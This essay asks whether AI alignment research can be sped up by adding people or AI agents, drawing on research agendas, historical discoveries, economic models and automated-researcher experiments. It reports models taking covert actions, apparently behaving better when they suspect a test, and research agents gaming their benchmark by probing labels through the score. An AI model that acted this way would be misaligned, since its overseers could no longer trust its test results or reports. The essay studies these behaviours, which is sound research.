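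Interpretability has only partial measures of success. Researchers can predict how switching off a concept will change a model's answer, then check the prediction. But they have no agreed test of whether an explanation is complete, which they would need to rule out a hidden goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now concentrates on problems where partial understanding helps, and it judges its methods on tasks with measurable results. Measurable results make the work easier to divide among many people, but only for purposes that the tasks capture.

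### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight research looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. OpenAI researchers published the idea in 2018, then found in experiments with human debaters that a dishonest debater could make a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules that address this problem under certain assumptions.

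Nobody could have designed those rules to address the problem before the experiments revealed it, so the main line of this work is serial. The researchers also had to wait for better AI. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that his team had spent much of its effort over the previous year on infrastructure and larger language models, so that it could begin to observe what it wanted to study.

The UK AI Security Institute is trying to make more of this research parallel. Its alignment team said in its 2025 agenda that it would begin by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. The gaps in a sketch show what researchers still have to prove or test. The team expected it could state many of these gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, and fund specialists who had never worked on alignment to solve them. One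 of its first sketches was about debate.

This is the clearest attempt so far to turn serial work into work that a newcomer can take over from a written description. It relies on the sketch being roughly right. If an experiment shows that debate fails for a reason the sketch left out, the specialists may have solved problems that no longer fit together. The last step is also hard to measure. Researchers can count how often judges reach the correct answer when somebody already knows it, but scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

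### Behavioural evaluation

Evaluators learn how a model behaves by testing it in many situations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions). A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, one AI system acts it out with the model under test, and another scores the transcript for signs of deception and other unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's researchers tried 111 scenarios on 14 models. No scenario depended on the result of another, and a newcomer could write one in an afternoon.

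Interpreting the scores took more thought. In some scenarios, the model worked inside an organisation and came across apparent wrongdoing. The researchers recorded whether it tried to report this to outsiders. Some models did so even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The researchers suspected that these models were responding more to the story's pattern than to actual harm. Counting such reports therefore does not show what a model is trying to achieve, and running more scenarios of the same kind would only make the count more precise.

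Evaluation becomes more serial when models can detect that they are being tested. Evaluators then have to find what revealed the test, change it and try again, and a newer model may detect a different cue. A large staff can examine each model quickly, but it cannot gather several years of experience with successive models in one year, because the later models do not exist yet.

### Training fixes for known failures

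Once evaluators have found a failure, developers can try to train it away. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to reduce covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that matters to a task. They trained two models to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. In one model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

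This kind of work suits large teams. The failure rate can be measured, everyone can agree that lower is better, and several groups can try different training methods at the same time. AI agents can try them too, so this is a natural place to start automating alignment research. The work is still partly serial, because each round takes at least as long as a training run and the next round has to address the problems that remain.

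The same experiment also revealed a problem that more training runs would not solve. After training, the models more often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it. To find out, developers need tests that a model cannot recognise or a way to read its intentions directly, and they depend on evaluators and interpretability researchers for these. A project's longest chain of dependent steps can include several types of work, even when the team responsible does only the most parallelisable of them.

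### The types compared

The table applies the four tests to each type. Its entries are judgements based on the agendas above. Nobody has measured the serial depth of any type, and another agenda of the same type might deserve different entries.

| Type of work | Does each step depend on the last result? | Can a newcomer take over in writing? | Is there an agreed measure? | Is there a minimum wait? | Judgement |
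|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of agency and optimisation | Mostly, because a new definition changes the theorems that follow | Only in part, because conjectures are easy to pass on and the sense of what to define is not | For proofs only, since nobody can score a concept | No outside wait, because theorists need no equipment | Mostly serial, since the choice of concepts comes before everything else |
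| Interpretability | Yes for new methods, which build on earlier ones; no for applying them | Often, because tools and code are public | In part, because researchers can check predictions but not completeness | Moderate, because each new model needs fresh analysis tools | Mixed, with serial invention and parallel use |
| Scalable oversight | Yes for new protocols, which respond to failures of old ones | Increasingly, as researchers write out separate subproblems | In part, because known answers can only stand in for unknown ones | Yes, because some studies need people or more capable models | Mixed, and more parallel if the written plan is right |
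| Behavioural evaluation | Rarely, because scenarios are independent until models recognise them | Yes, because a scenario is a short description | In part, because behaviour is easier to count than to interpret | Short for each test, but evaluators must wait for each new model | Mostly parallel, since many people can test one model |
| Training fixes for known failures | Between rounds, because each round starts from the remaining failures | Usually, because the failure and the training method are explicit | Yes for the visible failure rate; no for hidden failures | Yes, because a training run takes time | Mostly parallel within a round, because teams can compare methods |

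Premise 1 fits the theory of agency best, but the length of the chain is also least known there. The other agendas have some completed steps with dates. The time a team took to complete its steps is an upper limit on their serial depth, given the methods of the time. Anthropic's researchers went from their account of how networks store concepts to graphs of a large model's reasoning in about two and a half years. The debate researchers took about seven years to get from the first proposal to the rules of 2025, but only a few people worked on it, so the serial depth of those steps may be much less.

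Neither case took close to the 25 years in Soares's example, but the sample is biased because alignment is a young field, and a chain of work that needs 25 years could not have finished yet. The completed steps show that research can be serial and still move quickly, but they don't show whether the remaining steps, such as distinguishing a model with the intended goals from one that only behaves well in tests, will take a few years or several decades.

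## What the history of research shows about adding people

Fields older than alignment have had time to finish long chains of work. Soares gives Einstein's general theory of relativity as an example of work that takes one researcher several consecutive years. Many of Einstein's notes and letters survive, so historians can tell fairly precisely which steps had to wait for earlier ones and where help made a difference.

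### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

*Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* (Sauer, 2004) divides Einstein's development of the theory into three steps. In 1907 Einstein proposed that no experiment can distinguish a uniform gravitational field from steady acceleration in empty space. In 1912 he began to describe gravity with the metric tensor, which specifies distances in a curved space-time. In November 1915 he found the equations that relate the curvature to matter and energy. The steps could hardly have come in a different order, because nobody would look for equations for the metric tensor without a reason to think that gravity involves geometry.

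Eight years still overstates the serial depth, because Einstein was largely silent on the subject between 1907 and 1911. Meanwhile, others did work he later needed. Hermann Minkowski rewrote special relativity in four dimensions, and Arnold Sommerfeld and Max Laue developed the mathematics further. Max Abraham's rival theory of gravity had serious faults, but it showed Einstein how much the four-dimensional approach could do.

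The most useful helper was Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who had become professor of geometry in Zurich. By 1912 Einstein suspected that he needed the geometry of curved surfaces, but he did not know the mathematics. Grossmann searched the literature and soon found it in papers, the latest from 1901. The philosopher of science John Norton places this transition between late summer 1912 and early 1913, so the step took only months. A mathematician could have helped sooner only if Einstein had known what to ask for.

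Einstein needed almost three more years to get from the metric tensor to the right equations. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn show in Physics Today (2015) that he had considered nearly correct equations in 1912–13 and rejected them, largely because he misunderstood the role of coordinate choice in such a theory. He and Grossmann published different equations in June 1913. In September 1915 Einstein rechecked whether those equations let him treat the forces in a rotating frame as gravity and found they did not. In October he found a mistake in his argument that no other equations were possible. He submitted the final equations on 25 November.

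A colleague who repeated the rotation calculation in 1913 might have saved much of that time. But Janssen and Renn also argue that Einstein used the framework he had built around the wrong equations to develop the right ones, and that the key change was a new definition of the gravitational field. If so, some of the work on the wrong equations helped him reach the right ones, and a second person could have shortened only the part spent on undetected mistakes.

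The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the 1913 theory in the summer of 1915 and presented equations of his own five days before Einstein presented his final paper. Page proofs show that Hilbert's theory was then still closer to the 1913 version than to the finished one. Even so, he had come close within five months, starting from Einstein's results without having to repeat the years of work that led to them.

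### Fermat's last theorem, 1986 to 1994

Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample would produce a very strange elliptic curve. Jean-Pierre Serre made the suggestion precise, and in 1986 Ken Ribet proved that such a curve could not be modular, meaning that it could not correspond to a certain highly symmetric function. Fermat's claim would now follow from a proof that every elliptic curve of the relevant class is modular. Andrew Wiles started working on that proof when he heard about Ribet's result. Before then, he could not have known that it would be enough to prove Fermat's claim.

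Wiles worked almost entirely alone at Princeton for seven years. He spent a long time on an approach called Iwasawa theory, then dropped it in 1991 for a newer method developed by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach. In June 1993 he announced a proof. Checking it was the most parallel part of the project, with six referees each taking one part of the 200-page manuscript. Within about two months, questions from one of them, Nicholas Katz, had exposed a gap.

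Repairing the gap took another year. Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him in January 1994, but for months they made little progress. That September Wiles realised that the reason the Kolyvagin–Flach method failed was what he needed to make his old Iwasawa approach work. The proof appeared in 1995 in two papers, one by Wiles and one by Taylor and Wiles.

More readers might have found the gap earlier, though Katz missed it when Wiles took him through the same material in private lectures at the start of 1993. Nobody knows whether more people would have produced the proof in less than seven years. Most specialists thought proving modularity was out of reach, so hardly anyone else was trying. The field lacked a workable method until Wiles and Taylor found one, and four mathematicians, including Taylor, then extended the result to all elliptic curves by 1999.

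### The Polymath project, 2009

On 1 February 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on a problem in the comments of his blog. He asked people to post small, unfinished ideas instead of going away to work alone. The problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about long strings of symbols such as 1, 2 and 3. A combinatorial line is the set of strings made by replacing every x in a pattern with each symbol in turn. The pattern 1x3x, for example, gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. According to the theorem, any collection that contains a fixed share of all strings must contain such a line if the strings are long enough.

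Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved the density Hales-Jewett theorem in 1991 with advanced methods from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof of the case with three symbols. After 37 days he announced that the group had probably succeeded. By then, about 27 people had written roughly 800 substantial comments. The group went on to prove the general case. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009), published under a collective pseudonym, also gave the first estimate of how long the strings have to be.

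The steps of the proof run in sequence. If a collection contains no line, one can find a smaller set of strings with the same structure in which the collection takes up a larger share. Repeating this would eventually push the share above 100 per cent, which is impossible, so the collection must contain a line. *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2012) traces the idea to a similar argument that Miklós Ajtai and Endre Szemerédi published in the 1970s. The contributors searched for the proof in parallel, trying several strategies at once and quickly telling one another which ones failed, while participants in a separate discussion on Terence Tao's blog worked out small cases.

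The theorem had gone 18 years without an elementary proof when a few dozen people found one in under six weeks. This suggests that most of the delay came from a shortage of attention. But the group knew that the theorem was true, and any member could check a proposed step, two advantages that the alignment theorists in the last section lack.

A later Polymath project is a clearer example of what a crowd could and could not speed up. Groups improved existing methods very quickly, but both new methods came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Within months a Polymath group had improved his method enough to reduce the figure to 4,680. James Maynard then reduced it to 600 with a different method, which Tao found independently at about the same time. A second Polymath effort, which included Maynard, reduced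 it to 246.

### COVID-19 vaccines, 2020

Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March, the large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began in July, and regulators authorised both in December. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually cited as the fastest developed before then, took about four years.

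Vaccine developers normally test safety in a few people, then doses and immune responses in a few hundred, and finally protection in thousands. Between phases, they analyse the data and decide whether to fund the next one. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases in a single continuous trial that eventually included about 44,000 people. Several companies also manufactured doses before they knew whether their vaccine worked, accepting that the doses might go to waste. Governments often covered much of the financial risk.

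Extra volunteers helped because a trial needs a certain number of cases, and twice as many participants reach that number in roughly half the time. But more volunteers could not shorten the three or four weeks between the first and second doses, or the median of two months of observation that the US regulator wanted after the second.

The eleven months also came at the end of a much longer sequence of work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to modify messenger RNA so that it provokes less inflammation. Other groups spent years learning how to deliver it into cells, and by 2017 researchers working on related coronaviruses knew how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines use. The serial depth of this work may still have been less than 15 years, because part of the delay was due to lack of funding. Karikó had trouble winning grants in the 1990s and lost her path to a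 professorship. Money is not always enough, however, as HIV researchers have had large budgets for decades and still have no licensed vaccine.

### Forgotten failures and simultaneous discoveries

All four cases ended in success, which is why people remember them. To estimate how often long solitary work succeeds, one would also need to count the people who spent seven years on a problem without solving it, and few of them publish an account of the failure. Einstein belongs in both groups. He spent much of the second half of his career looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, with more freedom than he had in 1907, and never found one.

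Open collaborations have the same problem. The fifth Polymath project worked on a question of Paul Erdős about sequences of plus and minus ones, and it stalled. Tao answered the question years later, in 2015, by combining a simplification the group had found with a new theorem from outside the project, by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł.

Cases in which several people make the same discovery are better evidence about timing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). If two people independently reach a result within a few years of each other, it probably depended more on what their field already knew than on either person's unbroken effort. By contrast, Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but almost nobody used them until other botanists arrived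 at similar results around 1900.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out whatever only one person discovered, and some of the matches are loose. Hilbert learned the problem from Einstein, yet he would count as a co-discoverer of Einstein's equations if his page proofs had not survived. Still, simultaneous discovery is common enough to affect the argument about serial time. It can happen even when research takes a long series of steps, since Maynard and Tao both built on other people's results. But it suggests that the next step often depends on what a field has published, so someone else can take it if one researcher stops.

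This only works if a field has several people who are ready for the next step. There are so few theorists of agency that years may pass before someone else can build on a result. More theorists would shorten the wait without changing the number of steps.

### How output responds to more researchers

Four cases cannot show what usually happens, so economists have tried to measure it. The standard equation, as given in *Estimating Idea Production*, is

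growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at the time, and θ is a constant. A positive β means progress gets harder as technology advances. The exponent λ represents the "stepping on toes" effect, and the table shows what different values of λ imply.

| λ | Speed with twice the researchers | Speed with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the speed |
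|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 32 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 2.5 times | 100,000 times |

Economists disagree about which row is right. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour rather than by other resources. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies with values from about 0.1 to 0.85. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and calls it conservative.

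*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses a λ of 1 for its main results and 0.75 as a check, noting that there is no consensus on the value and that one economist has considered values above 1. Its better-known finding is that the density of transistors on computer chips kept growing by about 35 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. The later researchers were working on harder problems than those of 1971, so this does not prove that adding people hardly helps. Nor does it show how fast density would have grown if the industry had hired twice as many people in any given year.

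Bloom and colleagues also distinguish a sudden increase from a gradual one. A field that doubles within a year has to hire less suitable people and will probably duplicate work. A field that doubles over twenty years has time to train people and find them separate problems. Someone who expects a crash programme in alignment shortly before a deadline should therefore use a lower λ than someone planning steady growth.

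### What a low estimate can mean

Unlike serial depth, a λ of 0.2 sets no fixed limit on speed, but this makes little practical difference for a field of human researchers, since nobody can hire 100,000 times as many people. Why λ is low matters more, because some of the possible causes can be fixed.

Duplication alone can make a field's output grow more slowly than its effort. Suppose ten laboratories race to develop the same test and all finish after a year. The field has used ten times the effort of one laboratory and produced one test. The data would look the same if nine of the laboratories had spent the year waiting for the tenth to finish a step they needed. A list of who is working on what would have let the racing laboratories develop ten different tests, but it would not have helped the waiting ones.

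Falling average ability can have the same effect. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people tend to become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to this decline. Bloom and colleagues correct for it in part by measuring spending, since less able researchers earn less.

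Bad measurements can also make λ look low. If economists count the wrong researchers, or count patents after a change in patent law, effort and progress will seem only loosely related. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that often no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. An estimate near zero may therefore reflect poor data.

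Researchers also need time to learn what others have found. In a model from *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers take turns at random times, and anyone who has fallen behind must use their next turn to catch up before adding anything new. Right after a discovery, only its author is up to date. Others catch up one by one until someone who is up to date gets another turn and makes the next discovery. On average, a discovery takes about 12 turns with 100 researchers and about 25 with 400. The larger group takes turns four times as often but needs about twice as many per discovery, so it makes discoveries about twice as fast. In general, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the number of researchers, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

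Each discovery in this model builds on the one before, but adding people still speeds up progress without limit, because anyone can have the next idea and a larger group has it sooner. Extra people would not help if each discovery needed a fixed two years of thought. Premise 2 therefore depends on what takes up the time in each step. More people shorten the wait for someone to have the right idea, but they do not shorten the observation period in a vaccine trial.

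A high λ for a whole economy would not rule out long chains either, because new researchers can start new projects. Total output may rise in proportion to the number of researchers even if no existing project finishes sooner. None of these studies estimates λ for alignment or for any comparable theoretical field.

### Small and large teams

Some defenders of solitary work point to evidence that small teams do more original research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured disruption by looking at what later papers cite:

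D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 if later papers mostly cite the paper without its references, in which case it seems to have replaced the earlier work, and close to −1 if they nearly always cite both, in which case it seems to have developed that work. Average disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Almost two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same authors in teams of different sizes.

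In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the result comes from the formula for D. Larger teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to share at least one, which lowers D. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until the lists of all team sizes had similar lengths, disruption rose with team size. It also rose under a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. The new measure was much better than D at identifying papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours.

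Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), one of whom was an original author, replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They point to a prize-winning 1995 paper that reported an exotic state of matter in sodium soon after another group had produced it in rubidium. The paper clearly developed the earlier discovery, and D gives it −0.55, but the new measure gives it +0.61. A reference can pull the new score below zero only if more than half of the papers that cite the 1995 paper also cite that reference. Obscure references never reach that share, and most reference lists are full of them. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin and colleagues also found that larger teams still wrote more of the most strongly developmental ones.

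Their reply casts serious doubt on the new measure, but it does not fully support the original claim, because large teams could write more of the most developmental papers without writing fewer of the most disruptive ones. The dispute has little bearing on premise 2, because none of these studies measured how long the research took, and a field can double its staff by doubling the number of small teams.

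### Attempts to divide theoretical work

One idea from the forum discussion in the last section was to give theorists experts who answer questions on demand, and Grossmann did roughly that for Einstein. Alexander Grothendieck also had a lot of help when he rebuilt algebraic geometry, Soares's other example of serial work. In the 1960s Jean Dieudonné helped him turn his ideas into thousands of pages of text, and students in his seminar worked out large parts of the theory. The students could work in parallel because Grothendieck told each of them what was missing. The direction still came mostly from him, and much of his plan was unfinished when he left his institute in 1970.

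Alignment researchers have tried a few ways of combining people's work. John Wentworth used teams of three people with different skills in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute is trying to write out subproblems for outside specialists. Soares's attempts to get several theorists to work together failed. No published study seems to compare any of these arrangements with the same people working alone, so it is not known whether they save calendar time.

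The largest success in dividing a theoretical problem among many people is probably the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan with 16 steps. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages. Gorenstein announced its completion in 1983, although one part had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. He could write the plan because nearly two decades of earlier work, including a 255-page proof by Walter Feit and John Thompson, had shown which methods were likely to succeed. Even with that work done, many mathematicians thought him too optimistic. Alignment theorists do not yet agree on what such a plan should contain.

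## Whether AI researchers can shorten serial work

If AI systems can do research, a company can add copies of them far faster than a field can train people. But even a very large number of copies does little to shorten the serial part of the work unless each copy also thinks faster than a person.

### More copies and faster thinking

Imagine again a theory project with 11 person-years of total work and a serial depth of six years, and suppose that an AI system can do every task in it as well as a person. The project then takes this long:

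| | One copy | Twelve copies |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 11 years | 6 years |
| Ten times human speed | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Unlike extra copies, speed reduces the serial depth itself, because every step in the longest chain takes a tenth of the time.

Premise 2 is about people and computing power. A language model writes out its reasoning piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before, so extra computing power makes it easier to run more copies than to speed up each one. A second data centre, for example, can double the number of copies but will not double the speed of each. Faster reasoning mostly takes faster chips or more efficient models.

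Research also involves waiting. If a chain contains T years of thinking and E years of waiting for things like training runs, an AI that thinks s times as fast as a person shortens it from T + E to

T/s + E

years. Take ten steps that each need two months of thinking and a one-month training run. People would need 30 months, an AI twenty times as fast would need 11, and an infinitely fast one would still need ten. Theorists of agency hardly ever wait for equipment, so fast thinking could save the largest share of time in the most serial kind of alignment work. Unfortunately, that is also where researchers find it hardest to tell whether a step has succeeded.

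In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland examine the value of speed by imagining a slower AI company. It has 800 researchers and one week to work, while a normal company with the same total computing power has 4,000 researchers, some of them more able, and a year. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects the slow company to achieve much less than the normal one should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to achieve much more. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks the slow company would do nearly as well should expect little from automation.

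The comparison changes the number, speed and ability of the researchers together, so it cannot show how much speed contributes. Greenblatt and Lifland also acknowledge that slowing researchers down and speeding them up may not have symmetrical effects. If today's researchers are just fast enough to keep their computers busy, slowing them down would reduce progress far more than speeding them up would increase it.

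### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic has run the best-known experiments with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments by themselves. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem a small, weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The aim is to get the strong model to perform as well as it would have done with correct labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

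(A − B) / (C − B)

Here B is the weak model's score, A is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and C is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. A result of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. A computer can calculate this for any proposed method, which makes the problem outcome-gradable.

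Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, at a cost of about $18,000. The result is impressive, but the agents could invent methods while the people were adjusting existing ones. The agents also worked more hours, since two people working eight hours a day would have put in only 112 hours in a week.

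Wen and colleagues say that thousands of agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment did not test this, and its set-up suggests a limit. A single training run could take almost two hours, so 800 agents could not have done the 800 hours of work in one hour. The agents also read each other's findings and reused each other's code, so some of the later work probably depended on earlier results.

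The agents did much better when each had a different starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Agents without these suggestions soon converged on a few ideas, mainly variants of training the strong model on its own answers. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Copies of one model tend to approach problems the same way, so nine of them may explore less than nine people would unless someone gives them different starting points.

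In preliminary tests, more detailed plans made progress much slower. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large number of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work, and agents committed to them could not change course after an early bad result. Agents also did worse with a prescribed sequence of planning, coding and testing than without one. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that even on a problem with a clear score, researchers cannot plan all the steps at the start and assign them, because what to try next depends on the latest results.

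The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after they tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. People therefore had to keep examining the methods and repairing the test, and more agents would have given them more to examine.

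The best method also worked on new data, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had recovered 0.78 in the original experiment, so the 0.97 method may not have been tried at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up the transfer badly, though they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents started with.

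### Ten failures and a human comparison

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) covers a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train it out of a small open model. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, submitted it for scoring and started again. The five copies shared a forum and a leaderboard.

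The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On benchmarks that the agents had never seen, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The agents proposed about 1,600 methods, or roughly 32 each. At that rate, an agent in a full 48-hour run proposed one method every hour and a half, and half an hour of that was spent on training. Even if the agents had thought instantly, they could therefore have got through their series of attempts at most about three times as fast.

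For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people never saw a result or had a chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. The result still shows that being able to try something, see it fail and try again within two hours helps a great deal.

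Chen and colleagues list other limits. Benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents had to preserve general ability, but the test for this could miss moderate losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten models, by about 10 to 12 points for half of them, but the models still passed because the margin of error was so wide.

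In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap across all ten failures. The released model had closed 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that automated work on known failures may soon be useful, but such work depends on tests that run quickly. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on something for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

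### Tests that vary the number of agents

Trammell's proposed test would give groups of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time. None of the August study's ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time, does this. In one, the five agents could not see each other's results, and the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each version ran only once, and scores varied by more than this drop between repeats of the same version. In another, teams of five started from one human idea, from five different ones, or from none. The five ideas made the early attempts more varied, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

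Two larger runs lasted a week, with twelve agents working on ten failures at once. On the larger of the two models, the agents found their best method on the third day. None of the 112 methods they submitted in the remaining 80 hours was better. The runs used only one team size, so it is unknown whether sixty agents would have found that method on the first day.

Outside alignment, *AIRA_2* (2026) reports runs of up to 72 hours on AI research tasks with one, two, four and eight agents. Adding agents and adding time both brought diminishing returns. The formula fitted to these results assumes that enough agents would reach a perfect score however little time they had, so it cannot reveal a serial limit even if there is one.

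*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers experiments with up to about 100 agents. When the agents worked independently, the first 20 achieved between 60 and 94 per cent of the gain that 100 achieved, depending on the task. Agents in teams kept improving for longer as more were added. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the score by 1.27 per cent when they worked in a team and by 0.64 per cent when they worked independently. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than 100 individuals or one big team.

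These curves don't establish a serial limit, because returns can diminish even when no attempt has to wait for another. Suppose each agent makes one independent attempt and only the best one counts. The second attempt has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, but the hundredth has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating all the others. A better test would set a target score and measure how long 5, 50 and 500 agents take to reach it. If adding agents stopped reducing the time, the time at which it levelled off would estimate the serial depth with those tools. None of these experiments reports such a measurement.

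Agents also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with the research problem. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research tasks, progress typically stopped after about nine hours as the agents lost track of what they had done, and they spent the remaining time making repairs and repeating work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents beat one on three of four tasks, but their progress slowed as their records of earlier work grew, even when they could communicate. On one task, a team that periodically discarded its earlier sessions finished 15 per cent ahead of agents that worked separately and kept theirs. Agents that lose track of their work within hours would be poorly suited to developing a theory that takes ten years, however fast they could think.

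### Research without an automatic score

Both Anthropic studies used outcome-gradable problems, where an agent can always check whether its last attempt was an improvement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that feedback in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, whose authors then reviewed what the agents produced. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing for experiments.

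The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but gave the finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The experiments were too small or used artificial data, and the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

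How the agents used their time matters most for premise 2. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind could exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

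Six days is a lot of serial time for an agent that can rewrite a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Yet Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks would not have led these agents to a positive result. Faster thinking shortens serial work only if the agent can recognise that a step has failed and find a different one, because otherwise it reaches the same dead end sooner.

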